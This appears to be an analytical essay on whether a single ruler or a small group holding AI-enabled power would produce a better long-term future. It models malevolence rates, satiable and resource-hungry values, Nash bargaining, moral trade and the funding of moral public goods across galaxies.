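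But seeming trustworthy may be enough. *What is malevolence*, an essay on dark personality traits and the long-term future, explains that people with such traits tend to hide them, and that narcissists can be charming at first. Colleagues may like such a person slightly less but do nothing to stop them. People with sincere beliefs can have these traits too. According to the essay, Stalin probably had strong dark traits, yet he repeatedly risked death and prison for communism. Landay and colleagues, summarising their research for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, conclude that organisations completely fail to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies when choosing leaders.

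Conspirators also look for different qualities in their partners than the rest of the world would. They need people who will be loyal to one another, but such people may still be cruel to everyone else. A person with strong scruples is dangerous to a plot because they might report it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the people in a position to seize power are malevolent, and that they are three times as likely as the others to try. About 14% of those who try are then malevolent. If potential partners turn away half of the malevolent people and a tenth of the rest, the proportion falls to about 8%, which is still above the original 5%. Someone who can seize power with only AI's help avoids this screening, so on these figures a lone ruler is more likely to be malevolent than any given member of a group.

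### One cruel ruler among five

How common malevolence is depends on how it is defined. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies covering 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. The rate was higher among men and in samples from organisations, and varied with the test used. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* cites figures as high as 21% for some groups. *What is malevolence* reports survey data in which over 16% of more than 37,000 respondents said they would like to make some people suffer even if they had to suffer too. Herd thinks that less than 1% of people are sadistic towards most sentient beings, but that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power.

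A callous ruler might neglect everyone else and waste the universe, leaving the score near zero, while a sadist could push it far below zero. A 5% rate is reasonable for callousness but probably much too high for sadism, at least among the general public.

If each ruler has an independent 5% chance of being malevolent, a group of five has a 23% chance of including at least one malevolent ruler and about a 0.1% chance of including at least three. Whether five rulers are safer than one depends on how many of them it takes to do something terrible. The last column below assumes, as before, that the group shares one set of values with probability 0.8, and that these shared values include malevolence or its absence.

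| What it takes to carry out a cruel policy | Five independent rulers | Five similar rulers (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member can act alone | 23% | 8.5% |
| A majority must agree | 0.12% | 4.0% |
| All five must agree | 0.00003% | 4.0% |

A group of similar rulers is less likely to include anyone malevolent, but majority voting gives it almost no protection against cruel policies. Voting makes a cruel policy about 43 times less likely than under a lone ruler if the rulers are independent, but lowers the risk only from 5% to 4% if they are similar. The middle column may be closer to the truth, since colleagues are more likely to share an ideology than a taste for cruelty. But a malevolent leader who picked the other four could easily choose people who wouldn't object.

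Voting also protects only against rare faults. If selection raised the proportion of malevolent candidates to 20%, an independent group of five would have a malevolent majority 6% of the time, and at 50% voting would give no protection. Some of the worst mistakes might not involve malevolence. If nearly everyone who could seize power thought that conscious AI systems had no moral standing, a group of five would be as willing to exploit them as a single ruler.

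Requiring unanimity makes it almost impossible to adopt a cruel policy, but it also lets a single member block a good one. In the 23% of cases with at least one malevolent ruler, such a ruler could veto a ban on torture or an effort to rescue people, or demand something in return for agreeing. Unanimity is safest when everyone is protected unless the rulers decide otherwise, and dangerous when each ruler may do anything the group has not forbidden.

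Herd estimates that whoever is most likely to gain control of such an AI has a 1% to 10% chance of being a truly horrible person whose rule would have horrible results. Otherwise, Herd expects one ruler to turn out well, because Herd thinks secure power improves most people, while cousin_it expects terrible results from rule by one or a few. Yet Herd concedes that a small, cooperative group sharing one AI system would probably be safer than a single ruler. Roughly averaging the members' wishes would remove most of the danger from one very bad person, provided that no member could gain from a power struggle. If a group had five independent members and decided by majority, Herd's 1% to 10% for one ruler would fall to 0.001% to 0.9%.

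Averaging works less well if stronger wishes count for more. Suppose four of five rulers each care slightly about the welfare of strangers, scored as +1, and the fifth wants strangers to suffer, scored as −1. The average is +0.6, so the group treats strangers fairly well. If the fifth ruler's hatred is ten times as strong, the average is −1.2. To prevent this, the AI system would have to give each person's wishes the same total weight, however strongly that person felt.

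If each ruler does as they like with their own share, the number of rulers again makes no difference to the average share of the world's resources that malevolent rulers control, which is 5%. Having five rulers instead of one makes a total catastrophe much less likely and a partial one more likely.

Trade could make things worse. If easygoers sell distant galaxies cheaply, a sadist who always wanted more victims could buy them as easily as a bodhisattva could. Let *m* be the proportion of such sadists, *p* and *q* the proportions of bodhisattvas and rivals, and *h* the harm a sadist does with a galaxy, relative to the good a bodhisattva would do with it. Under the assumptions of the earlier expected-share formula, the score becomes:

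(p − hm)/(p + q + m) × [1 − (1 − p − q − m)^N]

With one ruler, the score is *p* − *hm*. Adding rulers moves the score further from zero but never changes its sign. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up a quarter of candidates, sadists make up 5%, and *h* is 1, the score rises from 20% with one ruler to 36% with five. If *h* is 10, the score falls from −25% to −45%. The calculation assumes that easygoers would sell to a sadist without conditions. Even slight concern for the victims might lead them to refuse, or to insist on a ban on torture, which would require almost no sacrifice from them.

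### The last survivor of a struggle

If five rulers fought until only one was left, the survivor might be worse than a ruler chosen at random from the five. How much worse depends on how much cruelty helps people win. Suppose again that 5% of candidates are malevolent, and that a malevolent ruler is three times as likely to win as each of the others. The survivor is then malevolent about 10% of the time, twice as often as a ruler picked at random. If malevolent rulers are ten times as likely to win, the figure is about 17%.

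Anderson and colleagues' findings suggest that selfish and aggressive people have almost no advantage in ordinary careers, which would leave the chance of a malevolent survivor near 5%. But nobody in those careers could kill a competitor or take permanent control of the world. Herd accepts that viciousness often helps people gain power, but points out that it often doesn't. Even if malevolent rulers always won, the survivor would be malevolent no more than 23% of the time, because in the other 77% of cases none of the five was malevolent to begin with. The chance could be higher only if the struggle made people crueller.

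## Rulers who can be satisfied and rulers who always want more

Whether several rulers can all get what they want depends on how many resources it takes to satisfy them. Rulers have *satiable values* if a limited amount of resources nearly fulfils those values, so that more adds little. With *resource-hungry values*, each further unit of resources counts as much as the last. In the earlier model of who buys the distant galaxies, easygoers have satiable values, while bodhisattvas and rivals have resource-hungry ones.

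Economists describe such differences with a *utility function*, a formula for how well a person does, by their own standards, with an amount *x* of resources. It can take several shapes:

- A threshold, min(x, T), rises until resources reach an amount T and then stops. Someone who needs one tablet of medicine a day gains nothing from a second.
- A logarithm, ln(1 + x), rises by about the same amount with each doubling of resources. Many people feel this way about income, so that going from $20,000 to $40,000 improves life about as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000.
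- A square root, √x, doubles when resources quadruple. A family might find a house four times as large only twice as good.
- A straight line, x, never flattens. A donor who pays for mosquito nets may care as much about the thousandth child protected as about the first.

These shapes lead to very different results in a large universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, containing about 10²² stars. The table shows what share of their maximum different rulers would reach with one galaxy and with half of all these galaxies. The threshold here is one galaxy, and resources in the logarithm are measured in stars.

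| Shape of the ruler's values | One galaxy | Half of all galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 100% | 100% |
| Logarithm | 53% | 99% |
| Square root | 0.0007% | 71% |
| Straight line | 0.000000005% | 50% |

A ruler with logarithmic values can be satisfied for most purposes, since 1% of the galaxies would bring them to 91% of their maximum satisfaction. A ruler with square-root values also gets diminishing returns, but one galaxy would leave them almost entirely unsatisfied.

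People may also spend fixed shares of their budget on different things, like a churchgoer who always gives away a tenth of their income. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* suggests that most people treat charity this way today, because they rarely give much more after learning that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. How someone divides their spending doesn't show how soon they would have enough.

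### Selfish and moral wants

Selfish desires can take a lot of resources to satisfy, whether a ruler wants more years of bliss or more copies of themselves. Forethought adds that a ruler might want to own galaxies just to have them, like collector's items.

Other selfish wants depend on what someone else has. A ruler who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival can never be sure of having enough, because the rival may build more. Two such rulers could put a lot of resources into a contest that leaves neither ahead. A lone ruler with the same vanity has nobody to outdo and might be content with very little, so sharing power can make this kind of want harder to satisfy.

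Moral wants can be fully satisfied. Someone whose only moral aim is to end poverty has nothing left to do once nobody is poor. Many people might feel that a happy civilisation around a few stars would be about as good as the future needs to be.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many moral views would stay satiable after careful thought. Even people who believe in a ceiling on value may have to act as if there were none. Suppose the value of the universe grows with the square root of all the good in it, and aliens have already created a million times as much good as humanity ever could. Humanity's contribution then covers only a short, nearly straight stretch of the curve, so using half of our resources well would achieve almost exactly half of the value we could add.

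A more formal argument also supports linear moral values. It seems odd that the value of helping someone here should depend on how many people are flourishing in distant galaxies, or flourished in the distant past. Forethought cites a result from population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Given some technical assumptions, only views on which value rises linearly with population, at a given level of wellbeing, avoid this dependence. People who find it more obvious that a good civilisation can be big enough may reject one of the assumptions instead.

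A moral ruler who needs few resources may still care about the whole universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a view that puts a low ceiling on the value of good things, counts bad things separately and weighs the two equally. If a pleasant society around one star gets halfway to the ceiling, one star's worth of suffering cancels half the value of a universe otherwise full of flourishing. Someone with this view would be satisfied with a single star of their own, but could not ignore what other rulers did with theirs.

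### Two rulers dividing the galaxies

Suppose that two rulers divide the 20 billion galaxies and neither minds what the other does with their share. Suppose also that a satiable ruler is satisfied with one million galaxies.

If both rulers are satiable, each can take a million galaxies and be completely satisfied, with 19.998 billion left over. They would conflict only if there were fewer than two million galaxies. Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues more generally that a great expansion of resources can bring competitors' aims closer together, partly because some desires are satiable. But abundance wouldn't help if both rulers wanted the same place, such as the Milky Way, for incompatible utopias.

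If one ruler can be satisfied and the other always wants more, both can still have nearly everything they want. The first ruler could take a million galaxies and be fully satisfied, leaving 99.995% of the total for the second. An equal split would be much worse, because the second ruler would get only 50% and the first would get more than nine billion galaxies they had no use for.

This works only if a small share of the galaxies nearly satisfies the satiable ruler. If that ruler's satisfaction instead grew with the square root of their share, 1% of the galaxies would bring them to only 10% of their maximum. For the two rulers to be equally satisfied, that ruler would need 38% of the galaxies and the other would need 62%, and each would reach about 62% of their maximum.

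If both rulers always want more, and they want the same kinds of galaxies for incompatible purposes, their percentages add up to 100 however the galaxies are divided. Each galaxy one ruler gains is an equal loss for the other.

| Pair of rulers | Division | How satisfied each is |
|---|---|---|
| Both satiable | 1 million each, the rest unused | 100% and 100% |
| Satiable and hungry | 1 million and the rest | 100% and 99.995% |
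| Square root and hungry | 38% and 62% | 62% and 62% |
| Both hungry | Half each | 50% and 50% |

Two rulers who always want more can do better than this if they want different things from the galaxies. One might care mostly about stars with rocky planets and the other about especially beautiful regions. They might also find a way to use the same galaxy for both purposes, or pool resources for something they both value.

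Rulers who always want more are not easier to satisfy together when their values are similar. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because she and Bob each want worship to honour only their own god, and no act of worship can satisfy both.

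In larger groups, the number of hungry rulers matters much more than the total number of rulers. Four satiable rulers would take only 0.02% of the galaxies from a fifth who was hungry, whereas five hungry rulers would get 20% each on average. A person with resource-hungry values would therefore lose little by sharing power with satiable people, but could lose a lot by sharing it with hungry people who want something else.

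### Whether great wealth makes people generous

Great wealth could make even a slightly generous ruler give away almost everything. Suppose that a person's utility is √x + 0.0005y, where *x* is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and *y* the number they spend on helping strangers. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds about 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.0005, the value of a dollar spent on strangers, when *x* reaches $1 million. If this person had $1 million, they would give nothing, despite caring about strangers. If they had $100 trillion, they would keep $1 million and give away the other 99.999999%.

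MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that wealth shifts spending towards the wants that are slowest to be satisfied, but they point out that these wants may not be altruistic. In a worked example from Forethought, a ruler has $100 trillion to spend on three wants. The value the ruler gets from basic comforts equals the square root of the dollars spent on them. Each dollar spent on copies of the ruler adds 0.025 units of value, and each dollar spent on a future that everyone values adds 0.000000000005. The ruler spends $400 on comforts and the rest on copies. Even if a dollar spent on the shared future added 99% as much value as a dollar spent on copies, the ruler would spend nothing on it, because neither want has diminishing returns and copies would always add slightly more. An ideology could take up the money in the same way, for example if a ruler wanted their religion to have as many believers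 as possible.

MacAskill and Moorhouse report very little correlation between wealth and the share of their money that people give, and possibly a negative one within rich countries. This suggests that wealth doesn't generally make people more generous. They also make a rough estimate that billionaires give about 6% of their investment income. It relies on an estimate that people with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022, and assumes that billionaires, who hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, gave about a quarter of that total.

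The richest Americans appear to give somewhat more. Using tax records, Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025) found in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* that the top 400 gave 11% of their economic income to charity in 2018–2020. That was 0.6% of their wealth each year, about twice the 0.3% implied by the worldwide estimate but still far below what the optimistic argument predicts.

Billionaires save most of their income, however, and charity may make up 20% to 50% of what they spend, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. So the 6% figure could be misleading if most of the savings eventually went to charity. Many billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a public commitment to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns against inequality, found that very few signers had given away half or announced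 wills that would do so. Others may still keep the pledge, since many are alive and people don't have to publish their wills.

Billionaires are also an imperfect guide to people who own galaxies. A founder may keep shares to avoid losing control of a company, and some rich people hold on to wealth to stay ahead of other rich people. A sole ruler with secure power would have neither reason to keep wealth. But advanced technology would give rulers many more things to buy for themselves.

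Fixed budget shares fit the evidence on giving better than the optimistic argument does. Forethought shows that people would spend this way if a selfish and a moral side of them bargained over the budget, and both sides had returns to spending that diminished at the same rate. If selfish value grew logarithmically with spending and moral value grew linearly, the moral share would rise slowly with wealth, from about 77% for someone with 100 units of resources to 92% for someone with a million. This change is much smaller than in the square-root example, where the same person goes from giving nothing to giving almost everything.

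### How hungry values could come to dominate

Easygoers may not stay easygoing once they have everything they now want. Forethought adds that they could also come to want more if they reflected further on their values, or if they gained technology that let one person benefit from vast resources.

A group of rulers might find it easier to satisfy everyone if they divided the galaxies early rather than late. Forethought notes that if people bargained over the future now, many would accept a deal that guaranteed them comfort and security. Once they were very rich, they would have both anyway, and they would bargain only over wants that are harder to satisfy.

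Even if people's values stayed the same, those with hungry values could gain resources by taking more risks. Suppose that a ruler can swap 100 nearby galaxies for 300 distant ones, with a 50% chance that one alien civilisation has already settled all 300. A hungry ruler accepts because the swap yields 150 galaxies on average. A ruler who values galaxies by the square root of their number refuses, because the swap has an average value of about 8.7 (half of √300), while keeping the 100 galaxies has a value of 10. Forethought expects such choices to leave people with satiable values in control of few resources.

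This argument is weaker when there are only a few rulers. A hungry ruler who staked everything on ten such gambles in a row would have about 58 times as many galaxies on average, but a 99.9% chance of having none. If thousands of hungry rulers took separate gambles, a few would probably win an enormous number of galaxies. With only two or three hungry rulers, the satiable rulers might well be the only ones left with any. If each distant galaxy had an independent 50% chance of being empty, the ruler with square-root values would accept the swap too, because they would almost certainly get close to 150 galaxies.

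Saving could have a similar effect. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that after full automation almost everything would eventually belong to the initially wealthy people who saved most and invested for the long run, or to their heirs. In the past, saving by the rich partly limited the inequality it caused. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as tools piled up, returns fell and wages rose. But robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were.

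Small differences in saving would then add up. Suppose two rulers start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends enough that their wealth grows by only 3%. The saver would own 87% of their combined wealth after a century and 98% after two. But not every ruler who always wants more would save, since someone who wanted as much pleasure as possible this year would spend heavily. Trammell also assumes an economy with secure property and continuing growth, which a permanent early division of the galaxies would rule out.

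Rulers who always want more could also buy out rulers who can be satisfied, for example by buying their distant galaxies at a low price. The sellers would lose control of most of the universe without giving up anything they wanted, unless they cared what the buyers did there.

### The advantage of having one ruler to satisfy

Having fewer rulers can sometimes leave more resources for common goods, which all the rulers value no matter who funds them. Satisfying one person's private wants takes fewer resources than satisfying five people's. Suppose each ruler's utility is min(*x*, T) + *kg*, where *x* is the ruler's private spending, T is the level at which their private wants are satisfied, *g* is everyone's total spending on common goods, and *k* is between 0 and 1. Each ruler spends on private wants first, because each unit adds 1 to their utility until they reach T, while a unit spent on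 common goods adds only *k*. If total resources are B, one ruler leaves B − T for common goods. Five rulers with equal shares leave B − 5T, or nothing if B is less than 5T.

| Total resources | Left by one ruler | Left by five rulers | Advantage of one ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5T | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
| 10T | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 100T | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 1,000,000T | 99.9999% | 99.9995% | 0.0004 points |

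The advantage of one ruler over five is always 4T/B, so it is trivial when resources are vast compared with private wants. If each ruler wanted one galaxy for private use, five rulers would leave only four fewer galaxies than one ruler would, out of 20 billion. Each ruler would have to want 50 million galaxies for the difference to reach one percentage point. Even then, the five could do better than a single ruler by agreeing to contribute to common goods, if *k* were above one fifth. Under that agreement, each unit a ruler gave up would bring five units of common goods, which would be worth more to that ruler than the private unit.

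The advantage can be large, however, if both private and common wants follow a square root. Under the general conditions that Forethought derives, a single ruler who cares equally about both devotes half of all resources to common goods, however large the universe is. Five such rulers acting separately devote only a sixth between them, because each has less to spend privately and so gains more from further private spending. If the five could make a binding agreement to contribute, they would devote five sixths. If the wants follow a logarithm instead, the shares for one ruler and for five acting separately stay the same, but a binding agreement raises the five rulers' share only to about half.

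A single ruler may be much better for common goods than five who cannot cooperate, even in a vast universe, but only if common goods have diminishing returns, as private consumption does. If the value of private consumption grows with the square root of the resources spent on it, while the value of common goods grows linearly, each ruler keeps a fixed amount for private use and gives the rest to common goods. The difference between one ruler and five is then trivial.

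One ruler has no advantage over several if people spend fixed shares of their budgets, because the total spent on common goods is the same however many rulers there are. One ruler also has no advantage if private wants take a lot of resources and are stronger than the wish for common goods. For example, a ruler who would always rather have another copy of themselves would leave nothing for anyone else, and so would five such rulers acting separately.

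## What a few rulers could gain by trading over their values

Five rulers can bargain with each other, while a lone ruler has nobody to bargain with. If each of the five wants copies of themselves more than anything else, a bargain may be the only thing that would get them to use resources for other purposes.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes two friends with different moral concerns. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, and she gives only about $100 a year to the poor. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat, because he thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and that Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Neither has changed the other's mind, but Victoria has roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, and Paul has secured several hundred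 dollars a year for the poor by giving up meat, which he will hardly miss.

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in moral views. One side's gain may be purely selfish, as when Victoria pays someone to stop eating meat. Bodhisattvas make this kind of trade when they buy distant galaxies from easygoers.

Rulers who govern jointly could trade votes instead of galaxies. Ord gives the example of a small party that holds the balance of power and votes for the government's bills in return for the policy it cares about most. On a council of five, a member who cared mainly about animals might support the other four members' plans in exchange for a ban on factory farms.

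### What each ruler could get without a deal

Bargaining theory starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each side would get if the talks failed. Nobody has a reason to accept less than that. Usually many deals would leave both sides better off, and the theory tries to work out which one they would choose. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed that two rational people would pick the deal with the largest product of gains:

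(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two people get from the deal, each by their own standards, and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get without one. Multiplying the gains favours balanced deals. Gains of 5 and 5 have a product of 25, while gains of 9 and 1 have a product of 9.

Nash's rule is the only one that meets four conditions, according to a proof in *Bargaining*, a set of university lecture notes. The two sides never pass up a deal that would be better for both. They get equal amounts if their positions are identical. The result doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each side's satisfaction. Ruling out deals they wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change the result.

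The notes also work through a case in which one player can secure about 2.14 without a deal and the other can secure 2. Under Nash's rule they end up with about 3.57 and 3.43. Each gains the same amount, so the player with the better alternative still ends up with more. Game Theory 101, a lecture course, explains that someone with a good alternative will walk away unless the other side offers more. A ruler's alternative might be good because they control more galaxies, have a stronger army or can count on more votes.

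For example, suppose one ruler cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom. A galaxy devoted to one ruler's aim is worthless to the other. But they could also build societies whose members are both blissful and wise, and each ruler would value a galaxy of these societies 80% as much as one devoted to their own aim. The table shows how close each ruler gets to the best future by their own standards.

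| Galaxies controlled (bliss, wisdom) | Result without a deal | Result under Nash's rule | Average of the two after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 80% |
| 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | 81%, 75% | 78% |
| 95%, 5% | 95%, 5% | 97%, 12.5% | 55% |

In the middle row, the two could build mixed societies everywhere and get 80% each, a gain of 10 points for the stronger ruler and 50 for the weaker one. The product of those gains is 500. Keeping about 6% of the galaxies for pure bliss would raise it slightly, to 506. The stronger ruler would then end up with more than the weaker one, who would still gain more from the deal.

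The last column can be read as an expected score for someone who thinks that either bliss or wisdom really matters, but not both, and that the two are equally likely. A sole ruler who cared about only one of them would score 50%. Adding a second ruler of equal strength would raise the score to 80%, but adding one with 5% of the galaxies would raise it by less than five percentage points. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse also stress that the outcome of bargaining depends heavily on how much power each side has. Having little power would matter much less to an easygoer, who might need only one galaxy.

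Real rulers might not follow Nash's rule. Nash assumed that both sides bargain equally well, but a ruler with a better AI negotiator might get more. His simple case also assumes that neither side can affect the other without consent, but rulers with armies can, so threats could change what each side would accept.

Nash also assumed that each side knows what the other wants, but rulers could gain by lying about what they want. Ord points out that Victoria has to trust that Paul would not have given up meat anyway, and that contract law cannot settle what he would have done. A ruler might similarly demand something in return for sparing a galaxy that they never planned to use.

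### Using the same galaxy for two purposes

A *hybrid good* serves two or more value systems with the same resources. An example is a society that is both blissful and wise. For two equally strong rulers with linear values, trade over hybrid goods can at most double what each gets. Each ruler can already get 50% of the most value they could possibly get by using their own half of the galaxies, and no deal can take them above 100%.

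The most that rulers could gain by trading rises with their number. Five rulers with a fifth of the galaxies each could in theory get five times as much, but only from a society that was close to ideal by five different standards. If each value system added to a society lowered what every ruler got from it by a fifth, two rulers would each get 80% of what a sole ruler could, instead of the 50% they would get by dividing the galaxies. Five would get 41% instead of 20%, and ten would get only 13% instead of 10%, while 25 would get far more by dividing the galaxies. The gain is largest with four or five rulers, at slightly more than double. Larger groups could match that gain by splitting into fours and fives, but not exceed it.

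These figures are probably optimistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that rulers with linear values would find hybrid goods much better than an equal split, because the best use of a galaxy by each ruler's values may be very specific. If a mixed society gave each of two rulers less than half of what they wanted, both would be better off dividing the galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that if nobody carried out destructive threats, compromise would fall short of a mostly great future only if the correct moral view is linear.

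Rulers can also trade because they differ about when or where they want resources, or how much risk they will accept. One ruler might want to help people alive today, while another might not care whether good things happen now or in a billion years. The first could use nearby resources immediately in exchange for a smaller share later. Disagreements about facts drive much of today's stock trading, but they might become less common if every ruler had superintelligent advice.

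Some conflicts are over something the rulers cannot divide, as when two want the Milky Way for incompatible utopias. Ord suggests that they could draw lots, with odds that both accept, or that one could take the prize and compensate the other. Compensation is often better for both sides than a lottery, but the loser has to want something that the winner can give. If neither ruler cared about anything outside the Milky Way, they would have to draw lots or take turns.

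### Paying together for what everyone values

Rulers with incompatible main aims may still share a weaker one. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor argue in Forethought's 2026 article on moral public goods that such shared aims could matter more than hybrid goods when values are linear. A *moral public good* is something, such as an end to poverty, that many people value for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. The economist Milton Friedman described the problem in 1962 when he wrote that many people might be willing to help the poor only if everyone else did.

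Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, illustrates this with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant. But each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so a noble values giving a dollar to a peasant at only one cent. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants get $1,000, which each noble values at $10. All the nobles would therefore vote for the tax, though none would give alone.

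With only five nobles, the same tax would bring the peasants $5 for each dollar a noble paid. Each noble would value that $5 at five cents, and so would vote against the tax. The tax would be worthwhile to the nobles only if there were at least 100 of them.

The general condition is simple if values are linear. Let a ruler's utility be

x + m·y

where *x* is the ruler's spending on a private good, such as copies of themselves, *y* is everyone's total spending on a shared good, and *m* is how much the ruler values a unit of the shared good relative to a unit of the private one. Each of N equal rulers has one unit of resources. If *m* is below 1, each of them spends that unit privately and gets a utility of 1. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets *m* × N. The deal is worthwhile only if *m* × N is at least 1, which means that N must be at least 1/*m*. Five rulers would have to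 value the shared good at least a fifth as much as their private goods.

In Forethought's example, this condition makes a handful of rulers behave like one. The example's single ruler has $100 trillion and values a dollar spent on copies five billion times as much as a dollar spent on a shared future. If 10 billion people all contribute to the shared future, each dollar that one person gives is part of a total of $10 billion, so it is worth twice as much to that person as a dollar spent on copies. Forethought gives figures for one ruler and for 10 billion people, and the row for five rulers follows from the same assumptions.

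| Who decides | Comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared future |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Five rulers, with or without a deal | $2,000 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people without a deal | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with a deal | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A deal among five rulers makes a dollar spent on the shared future five times as valuable to each of them, but still only a billionth as valuable as a dollar spent on copies. At least five billion people would have to join the deal before anyone gained.

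Five rulers behave differently from one if *m* is between 0.2 and 1. At 0.9, for example, a lone ruler would still spend everything on copies, while five rulers with a deal would spend everything on the shared good, and each would get 4.5 times as much of what they value as they would without the deal. At 0.1, the five would also spend everything on copies. If *m* were above 1, even a lone ruler would fund the shared good.

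Nobody knows what *m* would be. In its article on moral diversity, Forethought guesses that *m* is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between one in a million and 1. The last column below shows the probability, based on this guess, that a deal would be worthwhile.

| Rulers | Lowest *m* that makes a deal worthwhile | Chance that *m* is high enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5% |
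| 5 | 0.2 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 17% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 100% |

If the shared good were the best possible use of resources and copies were worthless, these percentages would also be the expected scores. Five rulers would score about 12% and one ruler would score zero. This is a larger gain than five rulers had in the earlier model of bodhisattvas and easygoers when nobody knew how common bodhisattvas were.

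However, the 12% depends entirely on the top of the range for *m*. If *m* were never above a tenth, five rulers would never fund the shared good. The article on moral public goods calls it quite plausible that people will value private goods thousands or millions of times as much as shared ones. If so, a handful of rulers would have no more reason to fund shared goods than a single ruler would.

The rulers don't all have to care equally, because those who care more can pay more. Suppose one of five rulers values a dollar of the shared good at 80 cents and the other four value it at 10 cents. Under an equal split, each would pay 20 cents, and the four would refuse. But if the first ruler paid 68 cents and the others paid eight cents each, all five would gain. In general, a deal is possible when the five values of *m* add up to at least 1. One ruler who cares a lot can therefore make a deal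 worthwhile for others who care only slightly, though that ruler's wealth limits the size of the deal.

The threshold applies only to linear values. With square-root values, as in the earlier comparison of private and common wants, a binding agreement among five rulers raises spending on common goods even if the rulers care very little about those goods.

Forethought also argues that a lone ruler might have a reason to fund shared goods if their choice were evidence of what similar agents elsewhere in the universe would choose. A ruler who funded shared goods would then expect those agents to do the same.

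### Rulers who let the others pay

Even if a deal would benefit all five rulers, each would prefer that only the others contribute. If *m* is 0.4, each ruler gets 2 when everyone contributes, but a ruler who keeps their own unit while the other four contribute gets 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6.

The rulers could agree that nobody pays unless everyone does. A ruler who refused would then end up with 1 instead of 2. Forethought considers such contracts too fragile for large populations because a single mistaken refusal would void them. If each person had a 1% chance of refusing by mistake, a contract among a thousand people would almost certainly fail, but one among five would succeed 95% of the time.

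A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign is less fragile than one that needs everyone, but people may hold out in the hope that enough others will sign. Forethought modelled this for a thousand people with an *m* of 0.01. Each signer would receive nine times what they contributed if the contract took effect, but it did so only about a third of the time. A small group has less to gain from a shared good than a large one, but could find it much easier to agree.

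However, the other rulers might not stick to an all-or-nothing rule. With an *m* of 0.4, four contributors would get 1.6 each after the fifth refused, still more than 1. The fifth ruler might therefore refuse and expect the others to go ahead anyway. If *m* were below 0.25, the four would not gain by going ahead, so refusing is less tempting when the shared good is only just worth funding.

Advanced technology might make the problem worse. Forethought warns that people who expected a deal could change their own values so that they no longer cared about the shared good, and nobody would then ask them to contribute to it. If every ruler did this, nobody would want a deal and none would be made.

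Forethought's preferred answer is a government that taxes people to fund shared goods. A council of five that ruled jointly could do the same, but five rulers with separate control would have nobody above them to collect the tax.

A deal would also achieve nothing if each ruler spent a fixed share of their budget on moral aims, as Forethought suggests most people do now. Someone who always gives a tenth would give a tenth whether or not four others matched it.

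### What the rulers might choose to fund

A shared good is something that all the rulers want, but it may not be worth having. Forethought mentions that people might pool their resources to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave huge regions of space as nature reserves. If an empty reserve has no value, it would have been better for each ruler to fund private pleasures.

Forethought doesn't expect this to outweigh the benefits, because most people's values are not directly opposed. It also suggests that if there is a correct morality, many people may care at least slightly about following it. The best use of resources would then appeal to a very wide range of people. But people might prefer societies of human-like minds even if other kinds of mind could flourish more.

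These reassurances are weaker for five people who took power together. They might hate the same enemies or be devoted to the same nation. Similar rulers are more likely to value the same good highly enough to fund it, but the rest of humanity is less likely to value that good. If five members of a nationalist movement all valued their nation's glory 90% as much as copies of themselves, they would easily agree to fill the universe with monuments to their country.

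Some of the rulers may also prefer a deal among themselves. Forethought describes a nationalist who would gain more by cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists than with all 10 billion people. The same could happen among five rulers. Suppose three belong to one nation and value its glory at 0.8, and all five value a common good at 0.3. Each of the three would get 5 × 0.3, or 1.5, from a deal with everyone, but 3 × 0.8, or 2.4, from a deal among themselves. If they chose their own deal, the other two would not gain by funding the common good alone, so it would get nothing.

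Under joint control, a majority can also take the others' resources, which is worse. If three of five rulers voted to divide everything among themselves, each would have 5/3 units. They would prefer to spend all five units on a shared good only if 5*m* were at least 5/3, so *m* would have to be at least a third. Majority voting therefore raises the threshold from a fifth to a third. If every ruler could veto a change, the majority could not take the minority's share, and the threshold would stay at a fifth.

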